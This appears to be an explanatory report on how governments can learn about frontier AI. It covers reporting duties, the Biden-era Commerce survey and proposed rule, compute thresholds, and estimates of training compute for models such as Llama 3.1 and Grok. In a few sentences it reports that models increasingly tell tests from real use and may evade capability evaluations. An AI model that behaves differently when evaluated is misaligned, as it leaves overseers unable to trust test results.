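# What governments need to know to oversee frontier AI: compute, infrastructure, access, developers, capabilities and the pace of progress

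## What a government needs to know about frontier AI, and why

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer without specialising in any of these tasks. The definition in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* covers any general-purpose model that matches or exceeds today's most advanced ones across many tasks. Laws differ on which models count as frontier AI. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides on its use and release.

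Frontier AI concerns governments because abilities that help a programmer or a biologist also help an attacker. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that wants to respond has to decide which companies a rule should bind, when to test a model and how soon to legislate. AI companies hold most of the facts relevant to those decisions.

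### How developers build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called the model weights. Developers set the weights by training the model. They first gather and clean a large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes these data and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, joined by fast networking into a computing cluster so that they can work on one job. Some developers own their clusters and others rent them. The size of a data centre is often given as its IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead.

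The next stage is post-training, in which people rate the model's answers or software checks its solutions to mathematical and programming problems. The developer then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. This stage needs less computation than pre-training, but a growing share of recent improvement comes from it.

Engineers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. For example, if each of 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the cluster runs at 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and completes 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Several rules use training compute as a rough proxy for risk and set a compute threshold above which a legal duty applies.

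Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. The developer may sell access over the internet, publish the weights for anyone to download, or use the model internally. Internal deployment often begins before a public release, and some models are never released. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but there are so many users that most AI computation already went to inference by 2024, as judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Newer models also work through long intermediate steps before they answer, so training compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do than it once was.

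A cluster for training a frontier model is hard to hide, but a copy of the finished model is easy to hide. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the model takes a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, and whoever has the weights can run the model.

### The information and the decisions it serves

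What a government needs falls into six categories. Different organisations hold the answers, and some of the answers exist only in pieces.

| Question | Who holds the answer | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** what can the model do, especially in dangerous fields? | The developer, and outside testers to whom it gives access | When to test, and which safeguards to require before release |
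| **Training compute:** how much computation went into the model? | The developer; in part the cloud provider, if the developer rented its chips | Whom a rule covers |
| **Infrastructure:** where do the large clusters stand, and how big are they? | Data-centre owners, builders and chip suppliers; much of it is visible from outside | Where to inspect, and what to protect from theft or sabotage |
| **Access holders:** who can use the chips, the weights or a restricted model? | Chip sellers, cloud providers and developers, each for its own customers | Whether export controls work, and whom to cut off after an incident |
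| **Developers and internal use:** who is training frontier models, and how do they use them in-house? | The developer, often alone | Whom to question, and whether duties should begin before release |
| **Pace of progress:** how fast are capabilities rising? | Nobody in full: developers know their unreleased models, outside researchers measure the released ones | How early to legislate, and how often to revise a threshold |

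An access holder is any organisation that can use chips, weights or a restricted model, whether or not it owns them. Access holders need their own row because the organisation using a chip is often not its owner. Most AI development runs on rented chips that customers reach remotely, as Sastry and colleagues point out, so a map of data centres and their owners doesn't identify the users. The usual remedy is a know-your-customer check, which requires the provider to establish who a customer is and who controls it. Banks have long had similar duties.

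Governments can also check information in one category against information in another. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) goes through what a company could tell a government before a training run begins. A testing institute could use the expected dates to keep staff free. Officials could use the expected compute to see whether the run will cross a threshold, and a description of the data might reveal biological sequences, an early sign that the model could have dangerous biological skills. A cybersecurity agency would know what to defend if it had the location of the cluster. Larger runs on more data tend to produce more capable models in a fairly regular way, so the duration, compute, data and expected capability ought to be consistent. If a company forecasts a modest model from an enormous run, an official has a reason to ask why.

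Belfield expects the paperwork to be light, because a company already has this information before it commits to such an expensive run. The more serious objections are that competitors could work out release dates and costs from the disclosures, and that a description of the data could supply evidence for copyright lawsuits. He would therefore publish some items and send others only to the home government. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a similar division in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Details of how a developer builds its models would go only to government, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to outside experts and to other developers that submit reports themselves. They acknowledge that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since a technique for controlling a model can also make it more useful.

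### Why the companies know more

A developer learns most of this by doing its work. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on legal disputes over AI, lists sources of the imbalance between developers and outsiders, including data, internal documentation, logs of how people use the system, expertise, compute and specialised tools. The last three are easy to overlook, but an outsider who obtains a model may still lack the chips to examine it properly, or the staff who would know which document to ask for. A ministry is in much the same position, and without a statute it cannot even ask a court to order disclosure.

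Other industries have narrowed this gap by law. Kolt and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where regulators may inspect new aircraft technology, and with finance, where regulators have privileged access to new products. The American government usually learned of an advanced AI model only when the company announced it, until a presidential order in 2023 introduced reporting duties. European legislators were also caught by surprise. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act had no provisions on foundation models, the broad class of adaptable models that includes frontier models.

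Internal deployment makes the problem worse, because a model used only inside the company doesn't generate the customers, press coverage and complaints that a model on the market does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators can get caught in a circle. They need to know a company's training compute and its models' capabilities and uses to establish that a law applies to it, but they can compel the company to disclose this information only once the law applies.

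The company doesn't have all the answers either. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well, and performance in tests before release does not reliably predict performance in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which means that the developer's own tests could miss a dangerous ability. Even with all of the company's records, a government would still be uncertain about the first row of the table.

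### The evidence dilemma and the case for monitoring

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly and unexpectedly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, and the 2026 edition adds that bad measures can become entrenched. But waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared for a serious risk.

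People disagree about how much weight to give each of the two errors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues against waiting for "enough" evidence. It cites the ozone layer, where scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. On this view, the existing evidence reflects who was able and willing to gather it, so policy should aim to produce more. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that governments lose some options over time. He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. As it falls, and as more people acquire chips, a government that later wants to restrict dangerous training may no longer be able to. The wide range shows how uncertain the pace is. His argument matters most to governments that might want to halt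 or slow development. He says comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to a government that would be content with liability law and company reports.

One way to ease the dilemma is to pass a modest law early, mainly to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, interprets California's frontier AI law this way. The idea is older than the current laws. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, as they do inflation or road traffic, instead of convening experts after each surprise. They also suggested tracking who controls the talent, data and computing power. Without such a system, they predicted, the gap between governments and companies would widen, deployments would catch policymakers off guard, and "hurried, imprecise,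 and uninformed lawmaking" would follow. Their proposal was more cautious than most later ones. They wanted officials to examine products that any customer could buy and did not seek privileged access to company secrets, so their approach would cover very little of what happens before release.

Three years later, Sastry and colleagues turned to hardware. They define visibility as the ability to understand who develops, deploys and uses AI, and how. It is one of their three aims for compute governance, along with steering computing power towards chosen uses and enforcing rules. Compute suits this purpose because large clusters are physical and hard to conceal, operations can be counted, and very few companies make the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. The mechanisms they discuss include estimates based on public information, reports by cloud providers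 and developers, an international register of chips, and technical methods for checking what a cluster is doing without exposing private data.

A regulator's records of every large training run would be valuable to foreign spies and competitors, and a careless scheme could expose personal data. Measuring compute also misses some risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a specialised system that predicts the shape of proteins better than people can and needed less than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models took. It also mentions that several co-authors of the longer paper worked at OpenAI, and calls suspicion on that account healthy. Clark was also at an AI developer, Anthropic. But knowing too little is risky too. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken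 estimates of Soviet missile strength pushed the United States to expand its own programme.

### Five ways of learning

Governments can obtain this information through company reports, suppliers' records, outside observation, direct testing and forecasting. Company reports can cover the most, since only the developer can describe an unreleased model or a plan for next year. But they depend on the company being candid and on the government knowing whom to ask. The UN Scientific Advisory Board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. Its suggested methods of verification are audits, tamper-resistant software records, mechanisms built into chips and protection for whistleblowers.

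Suppliers have less reason than developers to make a model look good. Chip sellers know what they shipped, and cloud providers know how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they bill for it. Data traffic also indicates how a cluster is being used, since one that serves the public needs constant internet traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. None of this shows what the model can do, and a supplier may be dealing with an intermediary rather than the real user.

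A government can use satellite images, building permits and published papers without anyone's consent. These sources help it find large sites but reveal little about what happens inside them. Most large data centres hold ordinary computing equipment, not an AI supercomputer.

The most direct way to assess a model's capabilities is a capability evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, especially in dangerous fields. It requires access to the model and examiners who know both AI and the field being tested, such as virology. If the examiners find a dangerous skill, that is solid evidence that the model has it, but they may fail to find one only because they had too little time or used the wrong approach.

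Forecasts are the only source of information about models that do not exist yet. Some collect expert judgement. Others extend a measured trend, such as the growth of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Because a law takes years to write and apply, legislators rely on a forecast even when nobody has written it down.

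### What a piece of information is worth

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty. Decision theory can measure the value of that reduction as the amount by which better-informed choices lower the expected loss. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model without safeguards does harm that costs 100. Safeguards cost 10 and prevent the harm entirely. A government that knows only this can leave the model alone, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, or require safeguards, at a cost of 10, so it should require them. With perfect knowledge, it would require safeguards only for dangerous models, and the expected cost would fall to 0.2 × 10 = 2. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 10 − 2 = 8 per model.

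Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, it would flag 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones. Safeguards on these 24 cost 240, and the 4 dangerous models it misses cause harm worth 400, for a total of 640, or 6.4 per model.

| What the government does | Safeguards | Expected harm | Total per model |
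|---|---|---|---|
| Requires no safeguards | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Requires safeguards for every model | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Follows the imperfect test | 2.4 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Knows which models are dangerous | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The test is worth 3.6 per model, minus the cost of running it. That value depends heavily on how many dangerous models it misses. If it caught only 60% of them, the total would be exactly 10, the same as requiring safeguards for every model, so the test would add nothing. The test also loses its value if the harm from a dangerous model is large enough. Of the 76 models that pass the original test, 4 are dangerous, or about 5%. If the harm exceeds 190, a government would do better to require safeguards even for models that pass, so the test isn't worth paying for because its result can't change the decision.

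The example leaves out several problems. Nobody knows the 20% or the test's error rates precisely, and a model that recognises the test may raise those error rates. Safeguards can fail. Testing takes time, during which someone may steal the weights or the developer may already be using the model in its own work. An average over a hundred models is also little reassurance if a single model causes irreversible harm.

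## The United States reporting order of 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 the American government set out to make companies disclose much of this information. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was more than 100 pages long and touched on most areas of AI policy. One short passage, section 4.2(a), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. The Commerce Department sent out one mandatory survey and drafted a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

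### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. It defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and work in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses.

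A company developing such a model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to report:

- its current and planned training and development work, and how it protected the training process against physical and cyber attack;
- who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what protected them from theft;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done in response.

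Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. This duty applied to cloud companies even if they trained no models of their own. The order dealt with their foreign customers in a separate provision.

The distinction between owning and possessing the weights is useful because a developer may keep its weights on another company's servers. An official who knew only the owner would not know whose security to check.

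Companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This requirement was weaker than it looks because it did not oblige companies to run the tests.

### The survey of January 2024

An executive order instructs officials and does not by itself bind companies, so Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, according to a later Federal Register notice (2024). The same bureau administers export controls.

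If a company refuses to answer a survey of this kind, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations allow officials to issue a subpoena and then ask a court to enforce it. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be too small to deter a company that trains frontier models, but its executives would take the court order and the prison term seriously.

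Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the survey at Stanford University. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*, she said companies would share their safety data "so we can review it", but she did not say what the government might do after the review. The order gave her department no power to delay a training run or stop a release.

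### The permanent rule and its two triggers

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the survey and described the existing one as a pilot (*Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024). The proposal would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It kept the order's threshold for training runs but changed the one for computing clusters.

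| | Interim threshold in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training run** | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| **Run mainly on biological sequence data** | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| **Cluster: speed** | Theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, without sparsity |
| **Cluster: networking** | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
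| **Cluster: site** | A single data centre | No such condition |

Any training run above 10²⁶ operations would have required a notice, whatever the model was for, so a company wouldn't have had to decide first whether its model was dangerous.

Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models at the time, has a theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, meaning that each number takes up 16 binary digits. The cluster trigger of 10²⁰ operations per second therefore corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Chips never reach their maximum in real training because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the speed assumed in the earlier example, so a cluster of this size would reach the training threshold for a reportable model in about 29 days.

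The triggers would often have applied to different companies. A developer with 50,000 H100s would fall below the cluster trigger but could reach 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, so it would report the training run but not the hardware. A cloud provider with 120,000 H100s would report the hardware even if it trained no models. The proposed rule closed a loophole by dropping the order's single-site condition. Two data centres with 60,000 H100s each, joined by a fast enough network, fall below the order's threshold but count as one cluster of 120,000 under the proposed rule.

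The bureau settled some details of how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and "without sparsity" rules out the higher speeds that chip makers quote for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. But the draft does not name a precision, and an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit speed, 50,000 chips would reach the trigger, so the owner of 60,000 could argue that they were above or below it. In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), the technology trade group CCIA asked for consistent guidance on measuring compute and said the definition of a training run was unclear. The bureau had defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, but had not explained whether later rounds of training on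 the same model add to the original total.

A more basic objection was that compute is the wrong thing to count. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that the thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first warning was right. By the bureau's own account, 10²⁶ operations was more than had gone into all or virtually all models then in use, so officials would have learned about the next generation of models but very little about the current one. The burden on open-source projects is much less of a concern, because few of them could have come near such a high threshold.

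### From notice to answers

A company above either threshold would have had to email the bureau every quarter, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing the relevant activities it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to explain unclear ones. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop sending notices.

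The bureau's questions had to cover training activities, weights, red-team results and other information about safety or national security. The bureau could also ask about anything else, which Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered one of the draft's most important features. The compulsory topics did not include the location or computing power of clusters, although the order had demanded both. The bureau could have asked for them under its open-ended authority, but the draft did not require it to.

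Most industry groups accepted reporting but objected to the frequency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports. CCIA asked for annual or half-yearly reports and 60 days to answer questions. According to Bullock, Anthropic also asked for a half-yearly schedule and more time.

The schedule affects how much warning the government gets. Each quarterly notice covers the next six months, so every date falls within two successive notices. Half-yearly notices would cover each date once, and annual notices would leave half of every year without advance warning. If a company decided in late April to start a 29-day run on 1 May, the run would first appear in the July notice under the bureau's schedule, about six weeks after it ended. If the bureau sent its questions at once, the company would have until mid-August to answer them. With notices in April and October and 60 days to answer, the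 deadline would fall in mid-December, when the model might already have been on sale for months.

Companies rarely plan a training run of that size in two weeks, so half-yearly notices would probably have covered most such runs before they began. The notices would have worked less well for test results, which appear throughout development and go out of date quickly.

The bureau estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together and expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. CCIA called this a vast underestimate but offered no figure of its own. If the true number were ten times higher, each company would need about two full-time employees, a small expense for a business that can equip a data center with 100,000 of the most advanced chips.

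CCIA's objection to repetitive reporting was stronger. The bureau promised in its introduction that a company with no changes since its last report could simply confirm this, but the binding text did not give that option to a company whose reported cluster was still running. A final version could easily have fixed this.

Other critics thought the bureau was asking for too little. Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, recommended fuller reporting of red-team results, a confidential channel for employees and a chip registry. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also proposed letting company staff and third parties report voluntarily. Both proposals address a real weakness, because the bureau would have depended on each company to report itself and answer truthfully. The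 Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect premises and take sworn testimony, but the draft procedure used only written questions and answers.

### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Section 705 of the Act lets the president obtain information needed to administer it, including information for studies of whether American industry can support "the national defense". Congress has widened that term over the decades to include homeland security, critical infrastructure, energy production and space.

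The bureau based its argument on this language. It said that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know, in the bureau's view, how many companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so. It also had to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against sabotage, and whether an adversary could turn them into weapons.

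Critics saw this as a pretext. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, argued that the rule abused emergency powers because AI was not an emergency, and objected that the reporting had no end date. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Raimondo, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, described the requirements as ones that "Congress never expressly enacted into law". President George H. W. Bush had expressed similar unease when he renewed the Act in 1992, remarking that peacetime surveys under section 705 would intrude on Americans who own and work in businesses.

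Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, replies that the text of the Act does not limit its use to emergencies or arms production. Presidents of both parties had used it for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001 and blocking Chinese purchases of American semiconductor companies. The bureau had already surveyed the AI industry under section 705 in 1994. Bullock thinks critics can reasonably call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal.

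Bullock has the better argument on the wording of the statute. The critics' strongest objection is to the duration of the reporting. Surveys under section 705 had usually been one-off and ended in a study of an industry, and the bureau's regulations define a survey as a request for information that supports such a study. Quarterly reporting without an end date does not fit that definition well, which may be why the bureau proposed a new section of the regulations instead of repeating the survey. But the bureau can amend its own regulations, and the Act does not rule out continuous collection.

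Probably only one of the companies covered could have sued, and Bullock found no leading developer that objected to mandatory reporting in principle. OpenAI did ask the bureau to use the information only to ensure and verify "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which was the purpose stated in the president's order.

Using the Act also left the reporting duty politically vulnerable. The duty rested on a presidential order, so the next president could revoke it without the act of Congress needed to repeal a statute. Bullock would have preferred a statute.

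### Whether the information would be safe

Everyone involved agreed that the answers would be sensitive, because a complete set would contain the training plans and security measures of every leading American developer.

The law protected survey answers fairly strongly against publication. The bureau's regulations treat all answers as confidential, and officials may disclose them only if the under secretary in charge decides that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that refuses to answer. CCIA still wanted an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The existing ban on disclosure probably achieves that already, though adding an explicit exemption would have done the bureau no harm.

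These rules do little to protect the information from theft. Under the draft, companies would send their notices to an ordinary email address. CCIA asked for a safer channel, a description of the bureau's security measures and a commitment to collect no more than necessary. The bureau had not yet settled how to collect and store the information, which it called "extremely sensitive" in its notice, and it invited suggestions.

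Cruz worried instead that some of the officials carrying out the order, who had close ties to the dominant AI companies, might now receive secrets from those companies' rivals. He named a senior figure at the government's AI Safety Institute who had previously run a team at OpenAI. A ban on publication doesn't solve this, because an official can learn from a document without disclosing it. Limiting who may read each company's file would be more practical than excluding everyone with an industry background, which would leave few people able to understand the answers.

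### What remained after the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The bureau never finalised its rule. The new requirements would have become section 702.7 of its regulations, but that part still ended at section 702.6 on 20 July 2026, according to the government's online edition, eCFR's *Title 15*. The part still included the general provisions on mandatory surveys, so officials still had regulations under which they could send out another survey. A June 2026 order on access to models before release relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

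Companies answered the survey. In October 2024 the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that they had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. This press release appears to be the only official account of the responses, and it contains no company names, figures or locations.

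The estimate of zero to 15 covered companies is puzzling because the bureau published it more than seven months after sending the survey, when it should have been able to count the companies that had reported a run or cluster above the thresholds. It may have kept the range wide to protect the companies' confidentiality, or because it didn't trust the answers enough to give a number. The public record doesn't show whether any official made a decision because of something a company reported.

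## Training compute: estimating it from outside the company

Without a reporting duty, a government has to ask the developer how much computation was used to train a model or estimate it from public information. The best-known outside estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of notable AI models. These estimates can help determine whom a law covers, since the American reporting rule would have applied above 10²⁶ operations and the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵.

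Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, starts with the developer's own figure for training compute, if there is one. Otherwise, Epoch's researchers estimate the number of operations either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used to train it. They prefer the first method because hardware estimates usually involve guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

### Counting operations from the model and its data

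A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) and D is the number of training tokens, then training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. The network first multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. The training algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work, or four operations. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens are counted again for each pass.

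Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta published both inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta reports the same number, though this is weak confirmation, since its engineers probably used the same formula.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in a passage. NVIDIA has published a fuller count for this model, which comes to about 2.65 × 10¹² operations per token with passages of 8,192 tokens, compared with 2.43 × 10¹² under the formula. That is 9% more and would raise the total to 4.1 × 10²⁵, a difference too small to matter for most outside estimates.

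The error can be much larger for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. N should then be the number of parameters active per token, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses in its comparison of open models. If a hypothetical model had a trillion parameters, with 50 billion active per token, an analyst who knew only the total and used it for N would overestimate the training compute by a factor of 20.

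### Counting operations from the chips

The second method needs no knowledge of the model at all:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful work, is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI. Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format.

One of Epoch's worked examples shows that an estimate can start from very little information. OpenAI disclosed that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for roughly 2,500 days. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which the V100 has a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying the number of seconds in 2,500 days by the peak speed and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

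For Llama 3.1 405B there is less to assume. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a page of technical details that covers all three sizes of the model, gives 30.84 million hours of H100 time for the largest. On 16,384 chips that is about 78 days. Meta's engineers measured about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on each chip, or 41% of the peak, for most of the work:

(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

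This is 17% above the published figure. Attention operations probably explain about half of the gap, if Meta's measured speed includes them. Some of the rest may be time when the chips were reserved but did no useful work. Faulty chips alone interrupted training 148 times in the period for which Meta published a log. The two calculations use largely separate inputs and give nearly the same answer, so a government could use them to check a company's report. Officials could do the second calculation from a cloud provider's bills even if the developer told them nothing.

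### How errors carry through

Both formulas only multiply their inputs, so a percentage error in one input produces the same percentage error in the estimate. If the token count is 30% too high, so is the estimate. The Llama figures are an example in which an analyst has the correct chip-hours but has to guess the other inputs.

| Assumption about the H100s | Estimate (FLOP) | Compared with Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
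|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 30% utilisation | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 13% too low |
| 16-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 45% too high |
| 16-bit numbers, no allowance for utilisation | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 times too high |
| 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 times too high |

Either of the last two mistakes would put the estimate above the American threshold, although the true figure is well below it. Utilisation is also hard to guess because it varies with the software and the size of the cluster. NVIDIA reached 54% when it trained the same design on 2,304 chips.

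Errors in several inputs can multiply or partly cancel. Suppose an analyst knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.2, the utilisation to within 1.3 and the duration to within 1.5. If all three guesses are wrong by that much in the same direction, the estimate is off by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.5, or about 2.3. If the errors are independent, the likely error is smaller. Adding the squares of the logarithms, taking the square root and converting back from a logarithm gives a factor of about 1.7. But if the number of chips and the duration both come from a single rumour, there's no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

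Epoch AI grades its estimates by how close they are meant to be to the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate still counts as confident if hardware utilisation is guessed but everything else is reported. The grade is set by the least certain of a model's compute, parameter and data figures, so the compute figure may be more certain than the grade implies.

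### Estimates for closed models

OpenAI did not disclose the size, data or training hardware of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The usual estimate of its training compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, given, for example, in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of an estimate with the confidence grade "speculative", because the training duration and hardware come from second-hand reports. The error range for that grade, applied to 2 × 10²⁵, runs from 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes both the European and the American threshold. The real uncertainty may be smaller, since the grade is a coarse category, but a regulator could hardly defend a decision based on such an estimate in court.

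*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that Grok 3 was the first model Epoch's researchers estimated at more than 10²⁶ operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025. The public clues included statements by Musk, reported by Tom's Hardware, that pre-training used 100,000 H100s and ten times the compute of Grok 2, but these do not establish how long the run took. If it took between 60 and 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation, it used between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, but the whole range is above 10²⁶. A rough estimate is enough for a regulator when a model is far from the threshold, but when a model is close, even a good estimate may not show which side it is on.

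Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, eight times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, and cost $490 million. It started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up, so an error in the Grok 3 estimate would carry over to Grok 4. At 30% to 50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those hours correspond to between 2.6 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The lower part of the range may be more likely, because xAI put much of the added effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes. This involves generating text, which chips often do less efficiently than processing it in bulk.

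Newer models do not always take more compute to train. Epoch's researchers concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GPT-5 was the more capable of the two, so an official who used training compute to rank their capabilities would have put them in the wrong order.

There appears to be no published estimate of training compute for any closed model released in 2026. Epoch AI has begun to estimate how much computing capacity whole companies use, in a dataset it launched in September with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A company's total capacity only sets a ceiling for any one model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cites OpenAI's disclosure that it used 0.6 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 gigawatts a year later. An H100 server draws about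 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 1.9 gigawatts could supply roughly 1.5 million H100s. Using all of them to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation would take about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Newer chips do more work per watt, which raises the ceiling, but OpenAI's customers and experiments take up much of the capacity. The capacity figure is therefore consistent with a training run anywhere from far below 10²⁶ operations to dozens of times above it.

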